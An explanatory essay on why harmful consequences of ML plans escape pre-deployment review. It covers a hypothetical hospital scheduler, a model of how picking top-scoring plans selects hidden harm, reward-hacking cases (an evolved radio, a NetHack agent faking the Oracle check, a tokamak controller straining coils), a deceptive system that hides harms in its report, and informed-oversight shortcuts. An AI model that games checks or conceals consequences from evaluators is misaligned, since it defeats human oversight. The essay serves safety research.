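# Detecting undesired behaviour in machine learning systems before deployment: the explicitness and comprehensibility problems

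## Judging a system's behaviour before it acts

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. People who want to use one therefore can't check such rules for unwanted behaviour, and need some other way to judge the consequences of its actions before they happen. They do some of this before deployment, the point at which the system starts to affect real people, and some afterwards, whenever the system proposes a plan and someone has to decide whether to carry it out.

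That judgement can fail even when the system is honest and the reviewers are careful. In the explicitness problem, nobody states the facts that make a plan harmful, so the reviewers never consider them. In the comprehensibility problem, the reviewers have the facts but cannot follow them well enough to judge the plan. It is useful to distinguish the two problems because a longer report may solve the first but will often make the second worse.

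### From proposal to decision

A review of a proposed action has four steps:

1. The system proposes an action.
2. Someone predicts what the action would lead to. This can be a person, a second model or the system itself.
3. The evaluator (the person, team or assisting model that decides whether behaviour is acceptable) judges the predicted consequences against what people value.
4. The evaluator approves the action or refuses it.

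Step 2 should produce a causal chain, the sequence of causes and effects that leads from the action to some outcome that matters. The predictor then has to communicate this chain to the evaluator in a report, a table or a conversation. This is effortless when one person does both the predicting and the judging, but quite a lot of the chain can be lost when a model predicts and a committee judges.

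In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks a machine learning system to schedule its operating theatres so that waiting times are shorter. The system proposes a timetable that cuts waiting times by 12% and closes the gaps between operations. Staff had built the cleaning rota around those gaps, so cleaning moves to later in the day. Used instruments now stand longer before sterilisation, and six weeks later infections after surgery rise.

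Every step in that chain is ordinary. Someone who worked in the sterilisation department could probably have spotted the problem within minutes if anyone had shown them the timetable and the rota side by side.

### Why not wait and see

Prospective evaluation means judging the timetable by its expected consequences before anyone adopts it. In retrospective evaluation, the hospital would instead run the timetable for three months, count the infections and then decide. Waiting has a large advantage because the hospital can measure the consequences instead of having to predict them. Much ordinary software improves this way, and where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, there is little reason to do anything more elaborate.

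Waiting to see what a system does becomes a problem when harm is delayed, irreversible or widespread. For six weeks the hospital sees only shorter waits, so an evaluator who checks after a month finds a success. By the time infections rise, the season and some of the staff have changed, and someone has to work out which change was responsible. Going back to the old timetable can't help a patient who has already died. If the vendor had installed the same scheduler in two hundred hospitals in the same week, all of them would face the same risk at once. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn that even advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around them, and that the potential harm grows as machine learning enters hospitals, power plants and financial markets.

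Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) gives a further reason to judge a system before it acts. He conjectured that an advanced AI system that learns from experience, and runs much faster than human thought, might change its capabilities too quickly for trial and error to work. Results from a month earlier would then no longer apply. This concern has much less force for a hospital scheduler that engineers retrain once a year.

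Evaluating behaviour after the fact removes the need to predict it, but the evaluator must still judge it. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI system that writes stories and a human who scores them. The score means little unless the human understands what the system did. Plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect, because the detector may have to search far more texts than the copier used. A system that copies its story from an obscure book may well earn a high score, even if it is no cleverer than the human. The talk calls the underlying problem informed oversight: giving an evaluator what it needs to judge an action as well as the system that chose it could.

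Observations also cannot settle what to value. Steinhardt points out that failed predictions can reveal a system's false beliefs about the world, whereas a system with the wrong values may never encounter anything that corrects them. Evaluators have the same problem, since three months of hospital data can show how many extra infections there were, but not how many days' reduction in waiting time would justify one of them.

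### True value and estimated value

Some notation makes it easier to say where a review goes wrong. Let $x$ be the situation and $y$ the action. $U(x, y)$ is how good the action really is by the user's values, and $B(x, y)$ is the evaluator's estimate of it. Put zero at the value of leaving things as they are. The evaluator approves when $B(x, y) > 0$ and would like to approve only when $U(x, y) > 0$. A harmful approval is then a case where

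$$B(x, y) > 0 > U(x, y).$$

The opposite error, refusing a plan that would have done good, also matters because the good is lost. An evaluator who refuses every plan never approves a harmful one, but is useless.

Both quantities have parts:

$$U(x, y) = V(C(x, y)), \qquad B(x, y) = \hat V(R(\hat C(x, y))).$$

Here $C$ is what would happen as a result of the action, and $V$ is the user's values. If the outcome is uncertain, $C$ is a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and $V$ averages over them. $\hat C$ is what someone predicts and tells the evaluator, $R$ is what the evaluator takes in from that prediction, and $\hat V$ is the evaluator's attempt to apply the user's values to $R$. The explicitness problem arises in prediction, when a harmful consequence in $C$ is missing from $\hat C$. The comprehensibility problem arises in evaluation, when the consequence is in $\hat C$ but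 is missing from $R$, or so little of it comes through that the evaluator has nothing definite to judge.

Suppose the invented hospital counts each percentage point off its waiting times as +1 and would count the extra infections as −30. Then $U = 12 - 30 = -18$. If the review leaves out the infections, $B = 12$ and the evaluator approves. The evaluator has the right values and has added correctly, so rechecking the same report, however carefully, would give 12 again.

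In the explicitness version, the report to the hospital board lists theatres, surgeons and forecast waiting times. The cleaning rota is in another department's spreadsheet, and the report does not mention that used instruments would be left to stand. Every member of the board would understand the danger, and would have refused the timetable if the report had mentioned it.

In the comprehensibility version, the system simulates the whole hospital and attaches 40,000 rows of output, one for each tray of instruments. One column holds the expected delay before sterilisation, and another holds a coefficient used to forecast infections. The board has only an afternoon to review the plan, so its members read the summary, which covers waiting times, and approve. Alternatively, someone finds the coefficient but cannot tell whether 0.31 is alarming, in which case $B$ is close to a guess. The board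 has the information it needs, but someone has to translate it into "instruments will wait three hours longer, and infections will probably rise". The harm in this example can be explained in one sentence, but other harmful plans may not have such a short translation.

Many bad approvals involve neither problem. If an infection specialist had considered the delay and wrongly judged it harmless, that would be an ordinary forecasting error. If the board had understood the forecast and approved anyway, the fault would lie in $\hat V$, or there would be no fault, only a disagreement about what hospitals are for. The boundary between the two problems is also somewhat unclear. For example, a warning on page 900 of an appendix that nobody opens could count as either stated or unstated, and the choice probably does not matter much.

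### Where deception fits

Both problems can arise without deception, which means giving the evaluator a false belief because that belief leads to approval. The scheduler may have no data about sterilisation to conceal in the explicitness version, and it has disclosed everything in the comprehensibility version.

Daniel Dewey described the wider danger in similar terms, in a passage quoted in Conn's *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. A very capable system pursuing its task could find plans whose side-effects go against human interests, for instance by using physical resources that people would rather use for something else. Dewey's account doesn't involve any intent to mislead. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also lists "Detecting intent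 to deceive" under security, separately from the question of whether a correctly built system does what people want.

A deceptive system can exploit both problems. A scheduler that forecast the infections and expected the board to refuse could leave them out of its report or bury them in row 31,207. The board would receive much the same documents as it would from an honest scheduler with the same problems. Even very good evidence that a system is honest therefore does not show that its plans are safe, because an honest system's report can omit or bury the same facts.

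### Building the system right, and building the right system

Engineers have older terms for part of this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute survey distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Verification means showing with high confidence that a system satisfies formal constraints. Validity means ensuring that a system that satisfies them does not still behave in unwanted ways. Both start from a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must or must not do.

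Verification can be very strong for conventional software. The survey's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that other programs run on) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. AI systems are harder to verify, mainly because their designers know the environment only in part. One approach is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The invented scheduler could easily pass such a test, because it has no knowledge of sterilisation.

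A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions may be false, and the behaviour may then break the requirements. Or the behaviour may meet the requirements and still be highly undesirable, sometimes because φ has failed and sometimes because ψ was wrong from the start. The survey illustrates a wrong ψ with an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The robot will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again, so the designers should have required a clean floor instead.

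For the hospital, let ψ require that no theatre holds two operations at once, that no surgeon exceeds the legal hours, and that average waiting times fall by at least 10%. Let φ assume that the rest of the hospital runs as it did last year, with instruments reaching sterilisation within the hour. An engineer could correctly prove that the timetable meets ψ whenever φ holds, but adopting the timetable makes φ false because it moves the rota. Waiting times still fall by 12% and the timetable meets every requirement in ψ, but infections rise.

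Someone could add infections to ψ, but only if they thought of it, so the explicitness problem recurs as a missing clause in the specification. A specification that covered every side-effect might need thousands of formal clauses, and the board could then no longer tell whether it described the hospital they wanted, which is the comprehensibility problem. Nor can anyone prove that ψ is correct, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. According to the survey, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. A person therefore still has to do steps 2 and 3 for the specification, even if not for each action.

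Ordinary testing helps with some of this, but it misses bugs that appear only when a program runs for long enough or at a large enough scale. A model that predicts well on held-out data may also still behave unexpectedly in real use, as Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

### Opaque models and poorly understood ones

The opacity of the models is only part of the problem. Steinhardt's essay distinguishes two complaints that people often conflate, that a model is opaque and that it is poorly understood. A model is opaque when people cannot see how it arrives at its predictions. Steinhardt was writing about models with hundreds of thousands of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and current language models have billions. A model is poorly understood, in his sense, when people cannot predict under which conditions it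 will work, especially in new situations. To show how much conditions can matter, he cites a program by Daumé and Marcu for labelling names in text, which was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

Transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what a system will do. An engineer could read every rule in a fully transparent hospital scheduler and still fail to predict the infections, because the schedules cause them through a rota and a sterilisation room that are not in the model. A model that reads postcodes on envelopes may be quite opaque and yet predictable as long as the envelopes stay the same. The comprehensibility problem is separate from opacity because it concerns whether the evaluator can follow a plan's consequences, and even an opaque model can produce a plan that anyone can follow.

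Still, people can sometimes predict what a model will do by looking inside it, as in a hospital case reported by Nautilus. Caruana and colleagues had models that estimated the risk to patients with pneumonia, and a rule-based one learned that asthma lowers the risk. The records supported this because asthmatic patients had received extra care. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide who needed care could have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk. People caught the error because they could read the rule. Caruana and colleagues were certain that their neural networks (models made of many layers of simple numerical units) had learned the same thing, but the mistake might have been hard to diagnose in those models.

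It is uncertain how far this applies to today's largest models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that researchers could come to understand the models' inner workings before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, which implies that they don't yet. It is also unclear how anyone would know that they had succeeded. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger considers testing whether people who claim to understand a model can predict how it will behave on new tasks. He then doubts his own proposal, because it is unclear why success on some tasks should carry over to the ones that matter. Similarly, if an analyst had correctly forecast the waiting times under twenty hospital timetables, the board would have very little reason to think that she could foresee the infections under the next one.

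## Why powerful search finds solutions its designers did not foresee

Most machine learning systems get their behaviour from some kind of search. A program generates candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the ones that score well and varies those to produce the next batch. The candidates could be plans, circuit layouts or the parameters of a model. Designers can check that the scoring rule ranks the good solutions they have in mind above the bad ones, but the search also scores solutions that nobody has thought of, and the designers can't check the rule on those.

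A search can find unforeseen solutions without being exhaustive. A chip layout written as 1,800 binary digits has about $10^{542}$ possible settings, and no program will ever try more than a tiny fraction of them. An engineer also considers only a tiny fraction, mostly tidy layouts in which every part does the job its manufacturer intended. The program keeps a small change if it raises the score, however messy the layout is, and continues from there.

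In *Development phase unpredictable*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for properties of a mature system that are allegedly hard to predict while people are still designing, teaching or testing it. One of his examples is the unforeseen maximum. Developers write down a formal utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the system looks for the outcome with the highest number. If the system can search a rich space of strategies more widely than the developers can, they cannot tell in advance which strategy will score highest. They may know the whole function without knowing where its maximum lies, much as someone can write down an equation without knowing its solution.

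Testing a weaker version of the system may not help much. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) argue in *Advanced safety* that some difficulties, including unforeseen maximums, may not appear until a system is advanced, or may appear earlier only in a milder or different form. In that case, people who practised on weaker systems would have practised on the wrong problem. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but the cases below provide at least some evidence for it.

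### How choosing the best plan picks out hidden harm

An unforeseen solution may be perfectly good, but choosing the plan that looks best can favour plans with drawbacks the evaluator has missed, even when such plans are very rare.

Suppose a system considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 carry a harm that the evaluator does not see. Suppose also that the estimated values $B$ of the ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the harmful plans have the same spread but a mean of 3 because $B$ omits their harm. An evaluator who picks a plan at random gets a harmful one once in 10,000 times, but one who picks the plan with the highest $B$ gets a harmful one about nine times in ten.

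The reversal comes from the top end of the two distributions:

| Estimated value above | Expected number of ordinary plans | Expected number of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 50 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

At a score of 3 the harmful plans are still a small minority. Above 5 there is usually no ordinary plan left, while a couple of harmful ones typically remain. If the estimates are independent of one another, the exact chance that the top plan is harmful is

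$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 100\,\varphi(b-3)\,\Phi(b-3)^{99}\,\Phi(b)^{999{,}900}\,db \approx 0.91,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(b)$ is the probability of a value below $b$. The integral adds up, over every score $b$, the chance that a harmful plan scores $b$ while all the other plans score less.

A wider search is more likely to select a harmful plan, even if harmful plans are no more common. In a smaller search of 10,000 plans with the same proportion of harmful ones, which is just one plan, the top plan is harmful only about one time in five. The larger search reaches further into the high scores, where harmful plans dominate.

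The result depends heavily on how much better harmful plans look than ordinary ones. If the harmful plans' mean is 2 instead of 3, the top plan is harmful about 22% of the time. If it is 1, this falls below 1%, and if it is 0, picking the top plan is as risky as picking at random. If harmful plans tend to look worse than the others, picking the top plan is safer than picking at random.

Many harmful plans don't look better to the evaluator than harmless ones. A plan that wrecks the equipment will usually fail at its task too, so a search that rewards success will discard it. But some harms produce the benefit that the evaluator sees. The invented hospital's timetable, for example, cut waiting times by closing the gaps that the cleaners needed. A plan that can sacrifice something nobody is measuring therefore has an advantage over plans that must preserve it.

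Harmful plans can also look better because the prediction is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, includes one from Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained a small controller to play inside the imitation. In early experiments the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting a fireball during some runs, and that put out fireballs that had begun to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Because the controller was searching for a high score, it found errors in the imitation that worked in its favour. In the notation for true and estimated value, the search was maximising $B$, and one way to get a large $B$ is to find an action whose predicted consequences $\hat C$ are much better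 than its real ones.

### Tracing the surprise in physical systems

The problem persists even when a search works on real hardware. Measuring consequences instead of predicting them avoids simulation bugs, but the score still covers only part of what happens.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolutionary search to configure a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Using a corner of 100 cells, Thompson sought a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or a few external components to time the input. The circuit had neither, and each cell passed a signal on within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones,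 so many people thought the task would be impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the output voltage. A string's score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to become parents. It ran for 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 measurements, over two to three weeks while Thompson worked on a different project. By the end, the circuit appeared to work perfectly when he watched its output on an oscilloscope.

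Explaining how the circuit worked was harder. Thompson first traced every connection that could carry a signal to the output, which left about half the cells. He then had a program fix cells' outputs at constant values and keep each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance, and he checked faint effects by eye. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of these made the circuit work much worse.

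The score rewarded a difference in voltage, however the circuit produced it, and did not require the circuit to work on a second chip. Neighbouring components on a chip can affect each other slightly in ways the wiring diagram does not show. One layout probably happened to benefit from such an effect, so it scored slightly higher and survived, and later generations came to depend on the effect. Thompson could say only that the interaction was probably very local and might run through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer working from the diagram would have good reason to delete cells that the circuit needs.

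Later analysis of unconventional evolved electronics showed that engineers can answer some questions about a circuit without understanding all of it. For example, if they know how the circuit can fail, they can surround it with a simpler system that detects the failure and resets the circuit, though this helps only with failures that someone has identified.

Bird and Layzell's evolved "radio" (2002) relied on things outside the circuit board. As Dharna and colleagues retell the case, the pair asked for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing, to see whether the search would find another way. The score rewarded producing any signal, matching the frequency and keeping it steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly.

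The circuit that the search found was a radio receiver. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring encouraged this because it rewarded amplifiers early on, even when they amplified only noise, and because it sampled the output for just 2 milliseconds, over which a stray signal could look stable. Bird and Layzell write only that some circuits "seem" to have amplified signals in the air, and Dharna and colleagues do not say how long the pair took to work this out. A complete list of the parts on the board would not have helped a reviewer, because the radio waves came from computers that nobody considered part of the experiment.

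Riedmiller and colleagues worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center to train a controller for a tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in place. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine and could have damaged it. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team then removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully.

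This is fairly similar to the selection example. The reward did not penalise strain, so the controller could use the extra coils without lowering its score, and doing so gave it an advantage over a controller that didn't. The physicists caught the problem because they knew what the coils were for. They had never needed to write down a rule for using them, since no human engineer would have broken it.

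Unforeseen solutions can also be discoveries, and Mario Krenn describes one. In 2014 he wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical components in his laboratory and searched for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum correlation between particles. He gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible correlated states, so he assumed that the limit was $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions, but a week later the program had found a 10-dimensional state.

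Krenn needed a few days, and a lot of discussion with his supervisor Anton Zeilinger, to find out how the program's design worked. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either crystal could produce all the photons, and the two possibilities were in superposition, so the crystal of origin served as an additional degree of freedom. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about, and had applied it to a problem nobody had connected it to. After several more months, he and his colleagues understood a link to graph theory that physicists now use to design new experiments.

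An evaluator who rejected the design because it looked impossible would have lost all of this. Krenn could spend days studying it because no one needed a decision in the meantime. If it had been a plan that someone had to approve the same day, they could only have refused it or trusted the program.

### When a stronger search finds what a weaker one missed

The cases so far show searches going beyond what people imagined, but they don't show that a more capable search goes further than a less capable one. An example from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, bears on this more directly. Researchers often test systems on a task in which the player must get deep into the dungeon and reach a character called the Oracle. Earlier learning methods often failed at it. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded their system for exploring, using a language model's judgement of what counts as progress, and it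 succeeded 40% of the time.

The agent stayed on the first level of the dungeon, where it killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations in the game. While the player is hallucinating, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at each step, and eventually one looks like the Oracle. The program that checked for success detected an Oracle next to the player and marked the task as complete.

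This flaw had been in the test from the start, but the earlier algorithms had not found it. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their method found it because it explored more deeply and so came across rarer game mechanics. If they are right, years of clean results with weaker systems were very weak evidence that the check was sound, as Yudkowsky and alexei would predict. This is only one case, though, and the explanation is speculative. A Minecraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe points the other way. One system collected reward for items it had not really made, but a version better trained on the basics of the game did not learn to do this. The fake items, unlike the real ones, could not be used to earn the larger rewards that came later. More skill can make a shortcut unattractive if taking it means losing other rewards.

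### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* that such surprises are unavoidable in principle, because nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person.

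The proof rebuts the claim that someone can predict every decision, but it shows much less about predicting particular decisions. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Someone who needs a year to work out what a system will do in a second can predict its decision but can't replace the system. A person who runs an exact copy of the system in a realistic simulation can also learn what it will do without matching its intelligence, unless having the copy counts as part of that person's intelligence.

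Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and his definition of unpredictability rules out only predictions that are both precise and consistent. This makes his claim easier to defend, but also less alarming than the word "unpredictable" suggests.

Greater intelligence also seems not to explain most of the cases above. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. But Thompson's search, which recombined strings of bits and had no general intelligence, surprised people who understood chips well. Yampolskiy also quotes the view that a less competent system can be unpredictable if it searches a part of the space that humans find hard to handle. That view fits the circuits better than his proof does. It also means that evaluators have to consider unforeseen solutions before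 anyone builds a superintelligence.

An evaluator may need to predict only the outcome of a system's actions, not each action. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Similarly, in a 2016 Go game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that broke the conventions of the game. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalls that he and his colleagues were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and their confusion did no harm.

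Predicting a win is enough in chess and Go because the result is almost all that anyone cares about. The rules limit what the program can do, and a strange move has no effect outside the board. More generally, let $G$ be the set of available actions that achieve the goal. An evaluator who is sure that the system will achieve it, and knows nothing about how, can safely approve if

$$\min_{y \in G} U(x, y) > 0.$$

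Even the worst way of achieving the goal must be better than leaving things as they are. A chess program meets this condition easily, but the tokamak controller did not. The prediction "the plasma will be stable" would have been correct, but $G$, the set of ways to achieve that goal, included some that could break the machine. Removing the coils took those out of $G$, so the team did not have to learn to predict the controller's individual decisions.

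The condition is strict, and an evaluator who knows something about how the system chooses can often accept a weaker one. But replacing the worst action in $G$ with the average one would be a mistake. Yampolskiy says that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are undesirable and unsafe, but he gives no count, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. The selection example suggests that the argument holds even if harmful plans are rare, since a system can select a harmful plan when only one in 10,000 is harmful, if the harmful plans score well.

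People can also predict what a system will not do. Yampolskiy's survey of the opposing arguments includes the point that even an arbitrarily smart system should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such limits help evaluators because they hold however clever the search is, but they are only as reliable as the description of the situation. The people who thought Thompson's task impossible were right about how long a signal takes to cross a cell, but they assumed that a chip works only through its wires. Krenn multiplied three by three correctly, but on the assumption that each crystal produces one pair. Neither search broke a law of physics; the experts had treated the consequences of their assumptions as limits of nature.

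### What a collection of surprises can show

All of this evidence consists of anecdotes, which people repeat because they are surprising, so it cannot show how often search produces unforeseen solutions. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and selected 26 accounts from the responses and the public record. Of these, 16 are new and 10 were already public. The collection leaves out the thousands of training runs that ended with a dull and acceptable solution, because nobody sent those in. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps its own list of unexpected solutions, calls that list "highly incomplete", and even a complete list would omit the runs without a surprise.

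Collections of anecdotes also omit surprises that nobody noticed, which could make surprises look rarer than they are. Bird and Layzell discovered theirs by connecting an oscilloscope, and Klissarov and colleagues by looking at what their system was doing in the dungeon. A team that checked only the score would have reported a working oscillator or a record result in NetHack, and neither would have appeared in a collection of failures. Nobody knows how many reported successes are like this, so the true rate of surprises could be higher or lower than the stories suggest.

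Repeated cases are somewhat better evidence. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring systems stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the purpose of the game is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return. Because many systems failed in the same way, one unlucky run is unlikely to be the explanation. Different search methods have also found the same kind of trick in walking robots. An evolutionary method produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down with its feet off the ground, and reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues add that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have loopholes. This is only an opinion, but it deserves some weight because it comes from people who run such searches professionally.

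A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. Thompson's chip refutes the claim that a circuit must work through the connections in its diagram. The tokamak controller shows that a search can meet its stated goal on real equipment in a way that experts would forbid. Evaluators can use such cases to decide what to look for, but not to calculate how many plans are likely to cause trouble.

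Estimating that would require choosing the tasks before seeing any results and running searches of several strengths on each. Domain experts would then inspect the top-scoring solution from every search, even when nothing looks wrong, and a random sample of the other solutions. Comparing the rates of harm in the two groups would show whether selection concentrates hidden harm in practice as it does in the example, and whether the concentration grows as the search gets stronger. The inspection would take the most work, since even Thompson could not fully explain how a single circuit of 100 cells worked.

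## The explicitness problem: harmful consequences that nobody states

The invented hospital's scheduler has no data on sterilisation, so the board could not learn about the infections by questioning it. A more capable scheduler might have data on every department, and might have closed the gaps between operations because it calculated that no figure the board looks at would get worse. The harmful fact would then be somewhere in the computation that produced the timetable, but still not in the report.

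Only better data or a conversation with the sterilisation staff would help reveal the harm with the simple scheduler. The capable scheduler already contains information about the harm, and most of the proposals that follow are attempts to extract it.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem in a 2016 blog post. An agent A receives a situation $x$ and chooses an action $y$. An evaluator B looks at both and gives A a reward, $B(x, y)$, and training changes A so that it earns more reward. The aim is for the trained A to maximise the true value $U(x, y)$ "to the best of A's ability", as Saunders restates it in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

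Training uses only $B(x, y)$, so B's estimates have to be good enough to stand in for $U$. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a wiki that covers AI alignment, gives a condition for this: the estimate must be efficient relative to A. Roughly, A must be unable to predict which way B will be wrong about any action:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(x, y) - U(x, y)] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expectation given everything A knows. If this holds, the action with the highest expected reward is also the one with the highest expected true value. B can still make large mistakes about individual actions, as long as A's information gives no clue to them. A board that overrates timetables at random does not push the scheduler in any particular direction. A board that always overrates timetables without gaps does, and training will then produce timetables without gaps.

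Making B more intelligent than A does not guarantee efficiency. While choosing $y$, A may use what Christiano calls a logical fact, one that follows from information both agents already have but takes work to derive. B may be able to derive it too, but there are far too many such facts to derive them all, and B doesn't know which one A used. If someone multiplies two very large primes and shares only the product, a much better mathematician may never recover the primes, even though the product determines them. Arbital's example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A finds one and outputs part of it. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of B's solutions disagree with A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any solution.

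Training can give A a further advantage. A system that has adjusted its parameters over millions of examples may have picked up regularities that nobody has written down. B could look through the same examples but might well not find those regularities.

### Copying from a library

One of Christiano's examples is plagiarism. B wants A to write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library for reference, but B has time to look at only a small part of the library.

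Suppose the library holds a million books and B can compare the essay with 100 of them. If A copied from one book and B has no idea which, B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Even if B could check a hundred times as many books, B would still miss 99 out of every 100 copied essays.

The task becomes easy if B has a record of the books that A opened, because B can then read only those. A catalogue that logs A's requests can provide this record. B has no such record if A memorised the books during training, because a neural network's parameters contain no list of sources.

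### Counting the work with an oracle

Christiano also has a toy model in which we can count the work each side must do. A and B can both query an oracle $O$, a fixed function that maps 100-bit strings to 100-bit strings. The only way to learn what $O$ returns for a string is to query it, and each query takes the same amount of work. A receives a 10-bit string $x$ and must output a 100-bit string $y$ such that $O(y)$ begins with $x$.

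The honest method is to try one string after another. Each try has a $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, chance of success, so A needs about 1,024 queries on average. B can check the answer with one query.

There is also a shortcut, which corresponds to the copied book. A picks any 80-bit string $z$, appends $x$ twice to make the 100-bit string $zxx$, and outputs $y = O(zxx)$. This takes one query. The shortcut works only if the oracle has a regularity that makes $O(y)$ begin with $x$ whenever $y = O(zxx)$, so the oracle can't be completely random. The answer then passes B's check. But the user has no use for such answers, so their true value is 0, compared with 1 for an honest answer.

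To discover that A took the shortcut, B has to find a $z$ for which $O(zxx) = y$. There are $2^{80}$ (about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$) possible values, and trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 38 million years. More intelligence doesn't help B much, since the oracle has no other pattern to exploit. But if A handed over $z$, B could confirm the shortcut with one query.

B could also easily be misled about the odds that $y$ is worthless. For a given $x$, about $2^{90}$ strings pass the check and about $2^{80}$ of these have the forbidden form, so only about 1 in 1,024 passing answers is worthless. If B knew nothing about how A had found $y$, B might reasonably assume that it was fine. But if queries take a lot of resources, training will favour the method that needs fewer of them, and a trained A may output a worthless answer every time. This is the same selection effect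 as in the million-plan example, except that here the evaluator can't fix it by thinking harder about $y$.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, considers a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact that it could discover. Relying on A never to discover the regularity would be such a solution, even though the earlier algorithms never found the flaw in the NetHack check.

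### Large penalties for rare detections

Saunders proposes compensating for B's low chance of detecting a violation with a very large penalty. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the greater it must be.

Suppose a worthless answer earns 1 when B misses the problem and $-K$ when B catches it, and that B catches it with probability $p$. A loses by cheating, on average, if

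$$(1 - p) - pK < 0, \quad \text{that is, if } K > \frac{1 - p}{p}.$$

In the library, where $p$ is 1 in 10,000, any penalty above 9,999 is enough. In the oracle model, B can guess a single $z$ at random and test it. If just one $z$ would expose the shortcut, the penalty has to be about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. B never has to find the violation in practice, as long as A expects to do worse by cheating.

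Saunders acknowledges that the proposal needs two assumptions. The first is that B can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the violation, such as all the books in the library or all strings of 80 bits. It is hard to say what the corresponding set would be for a hospital timetable. The second is that A models the reward scheme correctly, which is difficult for a system that learns only from the rewards it receives. If A took the oracle shortcut a billion times, the chance that it would receive the penalty even once is less than one in a quadrillion. It would therefore learn to rate the shortcut highly, unless it could reason about a penalty it had never experienced.

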